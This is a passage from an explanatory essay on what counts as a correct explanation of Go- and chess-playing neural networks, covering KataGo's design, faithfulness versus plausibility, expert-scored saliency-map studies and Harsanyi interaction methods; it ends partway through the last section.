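# What counts as a correct explanation of a game-playing neural network

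## What an explanation of a Go network could be correct about

Game-playing neural networks learn to choose moves by adjusting millions of numbers, largely over games they play against themselves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one, and its successors play better still. A person cannot tell why the program prefers one move to another by reading its numbers. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, such as colouring the stones that mattered most to a choice or searching the network for something like a human concept. Testing a method properly requires a ground-truth explanation, which is an independently known correct account of why the network gave its output, to compare with the method's account. Nobody has one for networks that play Go at full strength, and it is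 not obvious what exactly it should describe.

### Stones, eyes and territory

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 on a full-size board. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and takes its stones off the board. Players use "group" more loosely, for stones, perhaps in several chains, that will live or die together.

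Whether a group lives depends mostly on eyes, the small empty spaces that it encloses. If a surrounded black group has only a single one-point eye, White can fill every outside liberty and then capture the group by playing into the eye. A group with two eyes can stay on the board for good, because White would have to fill both at once, and a white stone in either eye alone would have no liberties, which the usual rules forbid.

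A player's territory is the empty points that their living stones enclose. The game ends when both players pass, and under Chinese rules each player then counts stones plus territory. White also receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. The ko rule stops the players from repeating positions forever.

### The network and the search around it

KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu, has a typical modern design, which Wu describes in an edited interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy network is the part that gives each legal move a probability, and the value network is the part that estimates who will win. The first AlphaGo had a separate network for each job. Park (2022) recounts in *How to Make AlphaGo’s Children Explainable* that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that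 learned without human games, merged them into one. KataGo also uses a single network, but the two names remain convenient.

Around the network sits a tree search, a program that tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. In AlphaGo Zero, and with refinements in KataGo, the search starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

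Here $P_a$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n_a$ counts how often the search has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries for all the moves from the same position, $Q_a$ averages the value network's estimates for the positions reached through the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Each descent ends at a new position. The program runs the network there, updates the averages on the way back up, and starts again. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

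The network plays better with search than without it, and self-play training uses this difference to improve the network. The program plays games against itself using search, and training then moves the network's policy output closer to the moves the search favored and its value output closer to the game's final result. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats.

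The policy network's output and the program's move can differ, so they need separate explanations. Suppose the policy network gives a move 2 per cent and the program plays it anyway. Explaining the 2 per cent means accounting for one run of the network on one position, while explaining the move means accounting for perhaps thousands of runs on different positions and how the search combined the results. Part of this is easy, because the search can save its variations and visit counts for a person to replay. But every variation ends in a number from the value network, and the record doesn't show how the network produced it.

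*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) attributes the opacity of game-playing programs to both their learned models and their search, which often covers millions of possibilities. Explaining the search is its own subfield, called Explainable Search, which includes *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025).

### Three reasons for one move

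Suppose again that White's stones are safe and surround a black group whose only remaining space is three empty points in a row. Why does Black take the middle one?

An explanation of a network's move could be correct about the game. A black stone in the middle of the group's eye space leaves a one-point eye on either side, after which White cannot capture the group. If Black plays elsewhere, White takes the middle and the group dies. The full explanation is the whole tree of continuations, which a patient person can check against the rules without knowing who or what played the move.

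A strong player would justify the move in far fewer words, by saying that the middle is the vital point or that playing there makes two eyes. This explanation uses concepts that players have found worth naming, and it is correct if it captures how good players think about such shapes.

An explanation could also be correct about the computation that put a high probability on that point. The network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, might track something like how many eyes the group has. Or they might respond to a shape, three enclosed empty points, and raise the probability of the middle one whatever else is on the board. Both networks would play the same move here. But if the group already had an eye somewhere else, it would live without the extra move, so the eye-tracking network's probability for the middle point would drop while the shape-matching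 network's would stay high. Someone who explains the shape-matching network's choice with "it makes two eyes" gives the correct reason for the move in the game, the one a professional would give, but describes the network incorrectly.

A move in Go can also be right for a reason no player would think to give. Players learn early not to fill in their own eyes, but Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, report an exception on a board one line high and twelve long. With the komi at 1.5, their solver could prove a win for Black only after they removed a shortcut that skips most eye-filling moves. In one such proof, Black's 31st move fills Black's own eye, and White captures three stones on the next turn. Under positional superko, a player may never place a stone that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The sacrifice changes which positions can come up again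 later, and Black's win depends on it.

A player's justification for a move may not describe the player's own thinking either. Wu, a strong amateur, told Go Magic that he plays mainly by quick pattern recognition, with some reading of variations. If professionals play in a similar way, part of what they say about a move is a reconstruction too.

### Why the game supplies no answer key

Chess has a partial answer key for the question of why a move is good in the game. An endgame tablebase lists positions with few pieces left and gives the exact result of each under perfect play. The Syzygy tablebase covers every legal position with up to seven pieces, so *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) suggests it as a source of puzzles with checkable answers. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the usual construction, retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. It starts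 by marking checkmates. It then marks a position as a win if some move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to one marked as won for the opponent. Some of the correct lines look artificial and counter-intuitive to people. The table gives only results, so a player who wants to know the reason for one has to find it afterwards.

Even less of Go has been solved. Kharma and Schintke computed exact values for boards of up to 30 points, the current limit, including 5×5, 5×6 and 3×10. A few smaller boards, all only one line high, are still unsolved. Their solver takes 16 minutes on six threads to solve 5×5, while the previous best took over five hours. A full board has 361 points, and Wu says that even 6×6 has no rigorous proof.

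The solved boards also show roughly what an answer from the game itself looks like. A proof that one side wins names one move for the winner at each turn and covers every legal reply by the loser. The result can depend on a detail of the rules. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simple ko rule that earlier solvers used, but only 12 under positional superko. An explanation of why a move wins there could be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

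Even a solution of Go on the full board might not be enough to judge every explanation. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) distinguishes weakly solved games, for which we know the perfect result and a strategy from the starting position, from strongly solved games, for which we know both for every legal position. Checkers is only weakly solved. A weak solution of Go would leave the result unknown in many of the positions where we would like to judge an explanation. Park quotes the paper's point that a perfect network would only output a winning chance of 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so any other figure reflects incomplete knowledge.

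Strong programs can provide good guesses about some of what has not been proved. Wu ran KataGo for months on 7×7 and 8×8 boards. On 7×7, it confirmed many lines that people had worked out since the 1990s and found one place where Black seems able to do one point better. Wu calls this a strong program's opinion, not a proof. He also trained a specialised network for 9×9, and the resulting opening book still gives winning chances such as 70 per cent in side variations.

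Expert opinion is the other obvious substitute, but it can be wrong even about a problem people have studied for generations. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is a whole-board fight that amateurs and professionals have long analysed, and the original solution may be lost. Wu told Go Magic that an ordinary Go program is basically hopeless on it. He trained KataGo for a week on games starting from the problem, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says the program received no information about which moves people thought best. KataGo mostly reproduced the human analysis but departed from it at a few key points. Volunteers then spent months on further training and analysis, and the accepted view has since changed on both who wins and by how much. A researcher who had scored explanations against the accepted solution ten years earlier would have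 been using a wrong solution.

Experts can still judge much of what a Go program does. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jinseo, a Korean grandmaster, beat KataGo two games to one in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. But experts are a poor authority in positions where the program looks further ahead than they do. Researchers wrote in 2019 that Go has no exact ground-truth explanation, and the solved boards are still too small to change that.

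### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, help separate these questions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper is about language-processing models, but the distinction also applies to Go networks. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its users reach their goal.

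Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also argue against using human-made answer labels in the test, since a method should explain a model's errors as well as its successes. Nor do they accept better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system even though its highlights were unfaithful, because they could tell from the nicer-looking explanations when to trust the model.

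Comparing outputs is not enough to show how a program works, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different methods. For example, one sorting program might insert each number into its place among those already sorted, while another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The statement "it splits the list in half" is true of only one of them, but both return the same sorted list for every input, so their outputs can't show which. Counting the comparisons each program makes would quickly distinguish them, which is a reason to look inside. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state the assumption explicitly and leave its validity open. It is false for sorting, and there is no evident reason it should hold for Go.

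Knowing which inputs mattered to a network does not show how the network used them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes two small models that each receive a pair of numbers. One returns the second number, and the other returns 1 or −1 depending on whether the second number differs from zero. An importance map assigns all the importance to the second number in both cases, although the computations have little in common. Saliency maps, which score each square or stone by its importance to the network's output, have the same limitation in Go. Two networks could produce the same map while using the highlighted stones in different ways.

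A test built on human expectations can also give a faithful explanation a low score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a model for recognising handwritten digits that is so simple that its weights fully describe what it computes. They changed the weights so that the top left corner of the image added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The classifications didn't change, and accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. But a common metric, which checks whether the most important pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object, fell from 100 per cent to zero. The explanation was correct both times, and its score fell because the model had started doing something people don't expect.

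An explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be worth having. Explanations simplify, so a critic can nearly always find an input where one fails, and Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which kinds of input. This suits Go well, since an account of a network might hold for ordinary groups and fail on rare shapes.

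### Move 37

The most famous move by a Go program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Such a move was conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side, and several commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind's researchers later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand.

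The one-in-ten-thousand figure came from a policy network that had learned from human games, so it measures how rarely people choose such a move. The search still ranked the move first because of the positions that followed. The choice was therefore unusual, but the reasoning may or may not have been, so the move is not the proof of alien thinking that people often take it to be. Human players also weigh influence over the centre against territory at the side, and a program that weighed the same two things but reached a different conclusion would have played an unusual move for a familiar reason. The shape-matching network described earlier is the opposite case, because it plays the textbook move but chooses it in a way no teacher would recommend.

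There is a decent case that the computation inside a strong Go network must resemble human understanding. Liberties and eyes decide games because of the rules, whoever is playing. A value network that could not distinguish living groups from dead ones would keep mispredicting the winner, and training would keep correcting it until some part of its activations encoded the distinction. On this view, any player that becomes strong must develop similar concepts.

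The opposing argument starts with needs that human players have and a network trained by self-play does not. People have to remember positions, teach pupils and read out variations slowly, one at a time, and their concepts suit those needs. The network can combine thousands of faint regularities at once, and nothing in its training rewards computations that can be described in a sentence.

The evidence so far partly supports both views. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, as Park quotes it, reports that the program discovered fundamental elements of human Go knowledge from random play, and also strategies outside traditional knowledge. KataGo's results on 7×7 Go and problem 120 are similarly mixed. But all of this evidence concerns the moves and strategies the programs found. Agreement over moves is weak evidence of shared concepts, because different concepts can lead to the same move, just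 as different algorithms can produce the same sorted list.

### Hopes for a full explanation

Some philosophers doubt that anyone will satisfactorily explain the moves Go programs play. They argue that models generally become harder to explain as they become more accurate, and that Go programs are an outstanding example. Go programs seem unlikely to meet the usual standards for explainable AI, which require a system's reasons to be both intelligible to its users and true to its process. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that, in practice, a program can offer a winning probability, its expected continuation, and perhaps a score estimate, but it usually chooses moves by a superior judgement of the whole board that is hard to put in human terms.

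Park explores a related suspicion that merging the policy and value networks made AlphaGo's successors less explainable, because using separate networks to propose and assess moves resembled human reasoning. He concedes that nobody has proved the original AlphaGo was more explainable.

The pessimists are probably right that whole-board judgement is hard to put into words, but they have a weaker case for linking accuracy to obscurity. A chess tablebase is perfectly accurate, and a paragraph is enough to describe how it is built, though it doesn't provide the kind of justification a player would give. Researchers might likewise produce a faithful description of a Go network's computation that no player would find illuminating.

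Filan's *Challenge* (2021) sets a standard at the other extreme, which is to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan believes that safe human-level AI will require understanding what neural networks compute, and he proposed Go as the place to practise. Someone who met the standard could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copies its moves. They could also write a new program that plays just like it without copying its weights. When a commenter, weathersystems, asked whether this was the same as playing as well as the program, Filan replied that one could plausibly play an even game against it without knowing everything it knows.

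Other commenters doubted that the standard makes sense. One, interstice, suggested that much of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features, with weights that happen to predict the winner best and that nobody can compress. Interstice also asked what it would mean to understand a chess tablebase fully, beyond understanding the algorithm that built it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that the tablebase is easy on a "lazy" reading of the challenge, which only requires something that can answer any particular question about what the model knows. Another commenter, gjm, thought it close to impossible for one human brain to hold everything and play as the program does, but saw more hope in a procedure that explains any given decision comprehensibly, as long as the explanations fit into a reasonably consistent framework. Filan said he basically agreed.

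Such a procedure would still need a way to check whether its explanations are right. Filan requires that one be able to predict the program's replies to unfamiliar strategies. This test is fairly demanding, and it needs no answer key from the game or panel of experts. But it only checks predicted moves, so two explanations that predict the same replies would both pass even if only one described the computation.

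## Go and chess explanations scored against expert players

One possible substitute for the missing answer key is the opinion of strong players. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Explaining AlphaGo*, using the value network of ELF OpenGo, a public program that follows the AlphaGo Zero design. When a player adds a stone, the network's estimate of who will win changes by an amount that depends on the stones already there. Their method gives each stone on the board a weight, meant to measure how much it supports or opposes the new stone's effect. The result is a saliency map. They compared these maps with the judgement of Go players ranked four-dan, an advanced grade.

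### Tracing a move's effect to single stones

The method first narrows down the part of the board where the new stone has its effect. Ling and colleagues trained "student" networks to predict the value network's output from part of the board. Four students each receive a 13×13 region in one corner, and the regions overlap in the middle. Nine more receive overlapping 10×10 regions. No student can match the value network exactly, because each lacks the rest of the board.

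Another network then outputs a weight $\alpha_i$ for each student, and training adjusts these weights so that

$$\Delta \hat{y} \approx \alpha_1 \Delta y_1 + \alpha_2 \Delta y_2 + \dots + \alpha_n \Delta y_n$$

Here $\Delta \hat{y}$ is the change in the value network's output when the new stone appears, and $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the output of student $i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ vary with the position because a corner that decides one game may hardly matter in another. The new stone has most of its effect in the region where $|\alpha_i \Delta y_i|$ is largest. The method keeps the top 13×13 region and the top 10×10 region.

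The next stage traces a network's output back to the stones. Each activation in a convolutional layer is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, plus a constant. The method divides the activation's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to these products. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to an activation and the constant is zero, they get three quarters and one quarter of its share.

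This would show which stones matter to the value, but not which ones matter to the new move. So the method runs the network with and without the new stone, and multiplies each activation's share by the fraction by which the activation changed. An activation that accounts for a tenth of the output and changes by a fifth passes down a fiftieth, and one that doesn't change passes down nothing. Ling and colleagues did this for both selected students and the value network, then added the three maps together.

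So two of the three maps describe students rather than the value network, and a student could predict the right value by a different computation. Ling and colleagues give no figure for how closely the weighted students reproduce the value network's output, so it is hard to know how much of the final map describes that network.

### The players' labels and ratings

The four-dan players labelled how strongly each stone collaborates with the new one, regardless of whether it helps or hinders. The comparison also ignores the sign of the method's weights. Ling and colleagues point out that a white stone may appear to lower Black's chances, as expected, or to raise them, perhaps because White wasted a move on an ineffective stone. Because either sign can be explained, the sign could hardly have counted against the method.

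The Jaccard similarity between the players' labels and the method's weights was 0.3633. The players also rated the maps from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (perfect), and their mean rating was 3.7, between acceptable and good.

Ling and colleagues deny that an exact ground truth exists, because Go is very complex and different players analyse the same board differently. They also argue that AlphaGo's knowledge sometimes went beyond what people understood and that existing principles of play could not explain it. They add that human logic is usually not the only correct explanation, and that their maps should reflect the program's logic. They expected the maps to be close to human understanding without matching it exactly, but they did not say what score would be too low or suspiciously high.

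Players also supplied possible reasons for some of the weights. They suggested that one black stone scored highly because, together with the new stone, it splits White's stones into two groups and makes the left one easier to attack. These comments are sensible, but a good player can probably find a sensible comment for many pairs of nearby stones, including pairs that the network does not treat as related.

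### What 0.3633 could mean

Ling and colleagues do not print their formula for the Jaccard similarity. The usual version for two sets of weights, $p$ and $q$, that each add up to 1 is

$$J = \frac{\sum_v \min(p_v, q_v)}{\sum_v \max(p_v, q_v)}$$

Suppose a player gives three stones the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the method gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the smaller of the two weights for each stone gives 0.7, and adding the larger gives 1.3, so the similarity is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This is well above 0.3633, even though the method ranked the stones in the opposite order.

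The top line of the formula is the weight that the two sides share. The two lines always add up to 2, so a similarity of $J$ means a shared weight of $2J/(1+J)$. If Ling and colleagues used this version, 0.3633 corresponds to about 53 per cent. (If 0.3633 is an average over many boards, the average shared weight is at most that.)

It's difficult to say whether 53 per cent is good, because Ling and colleagues report no chance baseline. A flat map that gives every stone the same weight contains no information about the network. Yet if the players had spread their labels evenly over 53 per cent of the stones, the flat map would also score 0.3633. If they had concentrated on a fifth of the stones, it would score only 0.11, and the method's result would look much better. Even then, I would want to see the score of a map that favours the stones nearest to the new one, since players often care most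 about those.

The paper also doesn't report how much the players agreed with each other, or how many players and boards there were. If two four-dan players share only half of their weight with each other, the method did as well as another player would, but if they share 90 per cent, it did badly.

*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) measured this kind of agreement in chess. Two expert annotators checked which key points from grandmaster commentary appeared in computer-written comments on 25 moves. Their scores correlated at 0.835 with each other, and at 0.732 and 0.749 with those of an automatic judge. The judge therefore agreed with each expert a little less than the experts agreed with each other. The same comparison can't be made for Ling and colleagues' method.

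The rating of 3.7 has a similar problem. Players gave fairly good marks to maps that shared perhaps half their weight with the players' own labels. They may have recognised a reasonable alternative reading of the board, or they may have been generous to any map that looked sensible. Including maps from an untrained network would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Pálsson notes that saliency maps from randomly initialised networks can look quite similar to those from trained ones, and describes a study in which people using saliency maps to judge the importance of concepts were only 52 per cent accurate but felt very confident.

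### Chess puzzles with one correct move

Experts can judge explanations more reliably on chess puzzles, because each puzzle has a single correct move and a short line of play usually shows why it works. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) used 100 puzzles to test the saliency method SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). SARFA removes one piece at a time and reruns the chess program to see how its evaluation of each move changes.

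Simply measuring the change in value would highlight the queen in almost any position, because losing the queen makes every move worse. SARFA therefore looks at how the chosen move $\hat{a}$ compares with the alternatives. If $Q(s,a)$ is the program's value for move $a$ in position $s$, the relative value of the chosen move is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{a\neq\hat{a}} e^{\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat{a})}}$$

and $\Delta p$ is the amount by which $P$ falls when the piece disappears. If the removal lowers every $Q$ equally, $\Delta p$ is zero.

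SARFA also reduces a piece's score if removing it mainly reshuffles the other moves. It measures the reshuffling with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and converts it into $K = 1/(1+D)$. The piece's score is then the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A piece with $\Delta p = 0.6$ scores 0.69 when $D = 0.25$ and 0.17 when $D = 9$.

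Three experts with chess ratings above 2200, around master level, marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each puzzle, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means, roughly, that a randomly chosen marked piece would outscore a randomly chosen unmarked one 92 per cent of the time. Two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, did worse on the same puzzles. Puri and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed, but the comparison with earlier methods gives the 0.92 some context.

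The result is only weak evidence about neural networks, however, because the chess program was Stockfish 10, which combined a hand-written evaluation with search. Stockfish presumably chose the move after searching much the same line of play that the experts saw, so we would expect the experts' marks to fit. For the Go network MiniGo, Puri and colleagues offer only an illustration. They judge SARFA's map correct because it highlights a structure of four white stones and the black stones that may help to capture it, which is how a person would explain the move.

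The earlier methods may have been right about Stockfish, because removing an uninvolved queen does change its evaluation of the position. SARFA is better suited to explaining why the program preferred one move to another, which is what the experts had in mind when they marked the pieces.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces cannot show the importance of an empty square. This limitation matters even more in Go, where liberties and eyes are empty points. Ling and colleagues asked their players to label only stones, so neither the map nor the labels could show that a move mattered because of the eye it made. SARFA also scores each piece separately. If either of two stones is enough to keep a group alive, removing one at a time leaves the group alive, so both stones get a low score.

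### Saliency maps as hints

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

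SARFA's maps raised the share of solved puzzles by about 16 percentage points. Puri and colleagues write that maps from Iyer and colleagues' method were slightly better than no map, but they also report that players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as they did with no map, and took longer. The text and the figures can't both be right. Puri and colleagues also used their own implementation of that method, which may not perform exactly like the original.

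Even if the figures are correct, they mostly measure how good a hint each map gives. The maps explained the move that Stockfish chose, and a map that highlights the pieces involved in the solution narrows down where to look. An expert could colour in the same pieces by hand and probably help just as much. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating user performance as evidence of faithfulness applies here.

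Saliency maps seem to be useful mainly for hints of this kind. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that the maps rarely helped people classify images, even when experts viewed medical scans or sonar images from their own field. The maps were more useful when the task depended mainly on locating something. Solving a chess puzzle depends partly on knowing where to look, so the benefit that Puri and colleagues found is believable.

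### Changing the game to test the story

People who read a saliency map usually add a reason that the map doesn't contain. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

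Atrey and colleagues tested three such readings by changing the state of Atari games and redrawing the maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the bright area around it on the map did not reliably follow, although that brightness had suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

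This counts against the story about tunnels, but not necessarily against the map. The agent may have responded to that part of the screen without having a general concept of a tunnel. In that case, the map was faithful and people misread it.

The saliency maps did worse in their experiment with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the player's own figure. When Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with other numbers, such as random ones, the agent collected less reward, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same pattern as before. The maps therefore did not reflect a change that affected the agent's play. In another test, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter. Atrey and colleagues conclude that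 saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish explanations by themselves.

The same approach would work on the comments that players wrote for Ling and colleagues. One comment was that a white stone had a high weight because the new black stone reduced its space for making eyes. A researcher could give the white stone's group two secure eyes elsewhere and rerun the analysis. If the comment describes the network correctly, the new black stone should have less effect on the value, and the white stone's weight should fall.

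Looking at both numbers would help locate a mistake. If the effect on the value shrinks but the weight stays high, the map is probably wrong. If neither shrinks, the player has given a good human reason that the network does not seem to use. Comparing the map with the player's labels could not distinguish these two cases.

### Removing pieces and replaying the game

Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson scored explanations against game results instead of expert opinion. They studied Breakthrough, a game in which each side has only pawn-like pieces and wins by getting one across the board. They trained an AlphaZero-style network on a small board of five columns and six rows, then applied seven saliency methods to its value output.

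The program played each of 10,000 positions out against itself, once as it stood and once without the piece that a method ranked highest. In positions that the network rated even, the player to move won 51 per cent of the games when no piece was removed. Occlusion, the simplest method, removes each piece in turn and records the change in the network's output. Removing the piece it ranked highest cut the win rate to 31 per cent. Another method uses the network's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Removing the piece that method ranked highest cut the win rate only to 49 per cent.

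Occlusion did much worse in two other tests. In one, Pálsson and Björnsson gradually removed the pieces that each method ranked lowest, to see how long the player could keep winning. In the other, they checked whether a method gave a high score to the piece that would win the game four moves later, counting both sides' moves. LIME and Shapley value sampling, which vary several pieces together, did best in both. Occlusion probably had an advantage in the original test, because removing a single piece is what occlusion does. A ranking of explanation methods can therefore depend on the choice of test even when no human judges the explanations.

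Replaying games with a piece removed tests whether that piece matters to winning, at least when this program plays both sides. It tests an explanation of the network only to the extent that the network judges pieces correctly. If the value network overrates a useless piece, a faithful map would highlight it, but removing the piece would hardly change the results, so the map would get a low score.

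### When agreement with experts is evidence

Low agreement with experts may mean that a method misdescribes the network, or that it accurately describes a network that works differently from an expert. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that disagreement with human labels therefore cannot refute a method. In one experiment, a question-answering model gave the same answer on a large share of the examples when the question was removed. People consider the question crucial, so a faithful explanation of this model might well disagree with their labels. Similarly, a faithful map of the shape-matching Go network described earlier would highlight the stones around the three empty points and give no weight to the group's other eye, so a four-dan player would give it a low score.

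High agreement can be misleading too, because a method may score well by showing players what they expect. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps, which show how strongly a network's calculation for one point draws on the others. One map focuses on the white stones that survive to the end of the game, which the researchers interpret as a match with the human concept of life and death. They may be right, but they selected two games as illustrations, and whoever judges the match already knows which stones live.

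I think expert agreement still has some value. Ling and colleagues' method never used the players' labels, so a strong match would need some explanation. It could come from the board alone, for example because both the players and the method tend to pick out nearby stones. Researchers could check this by scoring simple maps that use no network, and by scrambling the network's weights and applying the method again. If the real maps did much better than both, the trained network would be the most likely source of the match. Neither Ling and colleagues nor Puri and colleagues reports these checks. Even then, the match would only show agreement about which stones matter. Checking for agreement about the players' reasons would take tests like the one with the two eyes.

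Researchers can also score an explanation on positions that were not used to produce it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests properties of Go positions on eight held-out positive examples, eight negative ones, and eight negative ones that closely resemble the positives. It also identifies three properties that hold after AlphaGo's move 37 but not after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. With so few alternatives, some properties might pass this comparison by chance. The held-out positions matter because they can expose an explanation that fits only the board it came from. However, a network could still evaluate all of those positions without computing any of the properties.

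## Stone combinations that add up to KataGo's evaluation

Researchers can also check an explanation against the network's own scores, without asking players whether they agree. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) required their explanation of KataGo's value network to reproduce the network's score whichever stones are removed from the board. They hoped to use the network to teach players things people don't know, so a test that rewards agreement with players would have been little help.

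The score is White's log-odds of winning, $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is White's winning chance as the network estimates it without search. A score of 0 means an even game, +1 means a 73 per cent chance for White, and −1 means 27 per cent.

### Credit for stones that work together

Suppose the rest of the board stays fixed, and the network's score is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.4 with only stone 1, 0.3 with only stone 2, and 1.2 with both. The separate effects add up to 0.7, so the stones are worth 0.5 more together than apart. This extra 0.5 is their AND interaction, because it appears only when both stones are present.

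For any set of stones $S$, the AND interaction is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score of the board that keeps the stones in $T$ and removes the others under study. For the pair, this gives 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. For three stones, the formula takes the score with all three, subtracts the scores of the three pairs, adds back those of the three single stones and subtracts the score with none. What remains is the part that no smaller set accounts for. The economist John Harsanyi proposed the measure in 1963, in work on bargaining.

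AND interactions need extra terms to describe redundancy. Suppose either of two stones is enough to keep a white group alive, so the score is 1 with one stone or both. AND interactions describe this as +1 for each stone and −1 for the pair. An OR interaction, which takes effect when at least one of its stones is on the board, describes it with a single +1.

Zhou and colleagues define the OR interaction by swapping presence and absence in the formula:

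$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all the stones under study, and $v_{\text{or}}$ is the part of the score that OR interactions have to explain. AND interactions explain the rest. Nothing in the network says how to divide a score between the two, so the method learns a division for every board. It looks for the one that minimises the total size of all the interactions:

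$$\min \sum_S \big(|I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. The principle has a lot of work to do here, because OR interactions make other exact accounts possible. The four scores in the first example also equal 0.9 for stone 1, plus 0.8 for stone 2, minus 0.5 if either is present:

| Stones on the board | Score | Using AND | Using OR |
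|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stone 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 |
| Stone 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.5 |

In the AND account, the stones help each other. In the OR account, each stone is worth a lot by itself, but having either one costs 0.5. A Go teacher would draw different lessons from these two accounts, and the scores cannot decide between them. The method picks the AND account only because its total weight is 1.2 rather than 2.2. (Mathematicians have proved more general results about explanations that are not unique.)

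*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), which the Go study builds on, describes Harsanyi's measure as the unique faithful one. This is true if only AND interactions are allowed, since four scores then determine the four numbers, but not if OR interactions are allowed too.

### Ten stones at a time

Zhou and colleagues generated positions by having KataGo play against itself on a full-size board. In each position they selected ten stones, five of each colour, and treated the others as fixed background. Each of the ten stones can be present or absent, which gives 1,024 boards to score, and each extra stone would double that number. Ten stones have 1,023 possible AND interactions and as many OR interactions.

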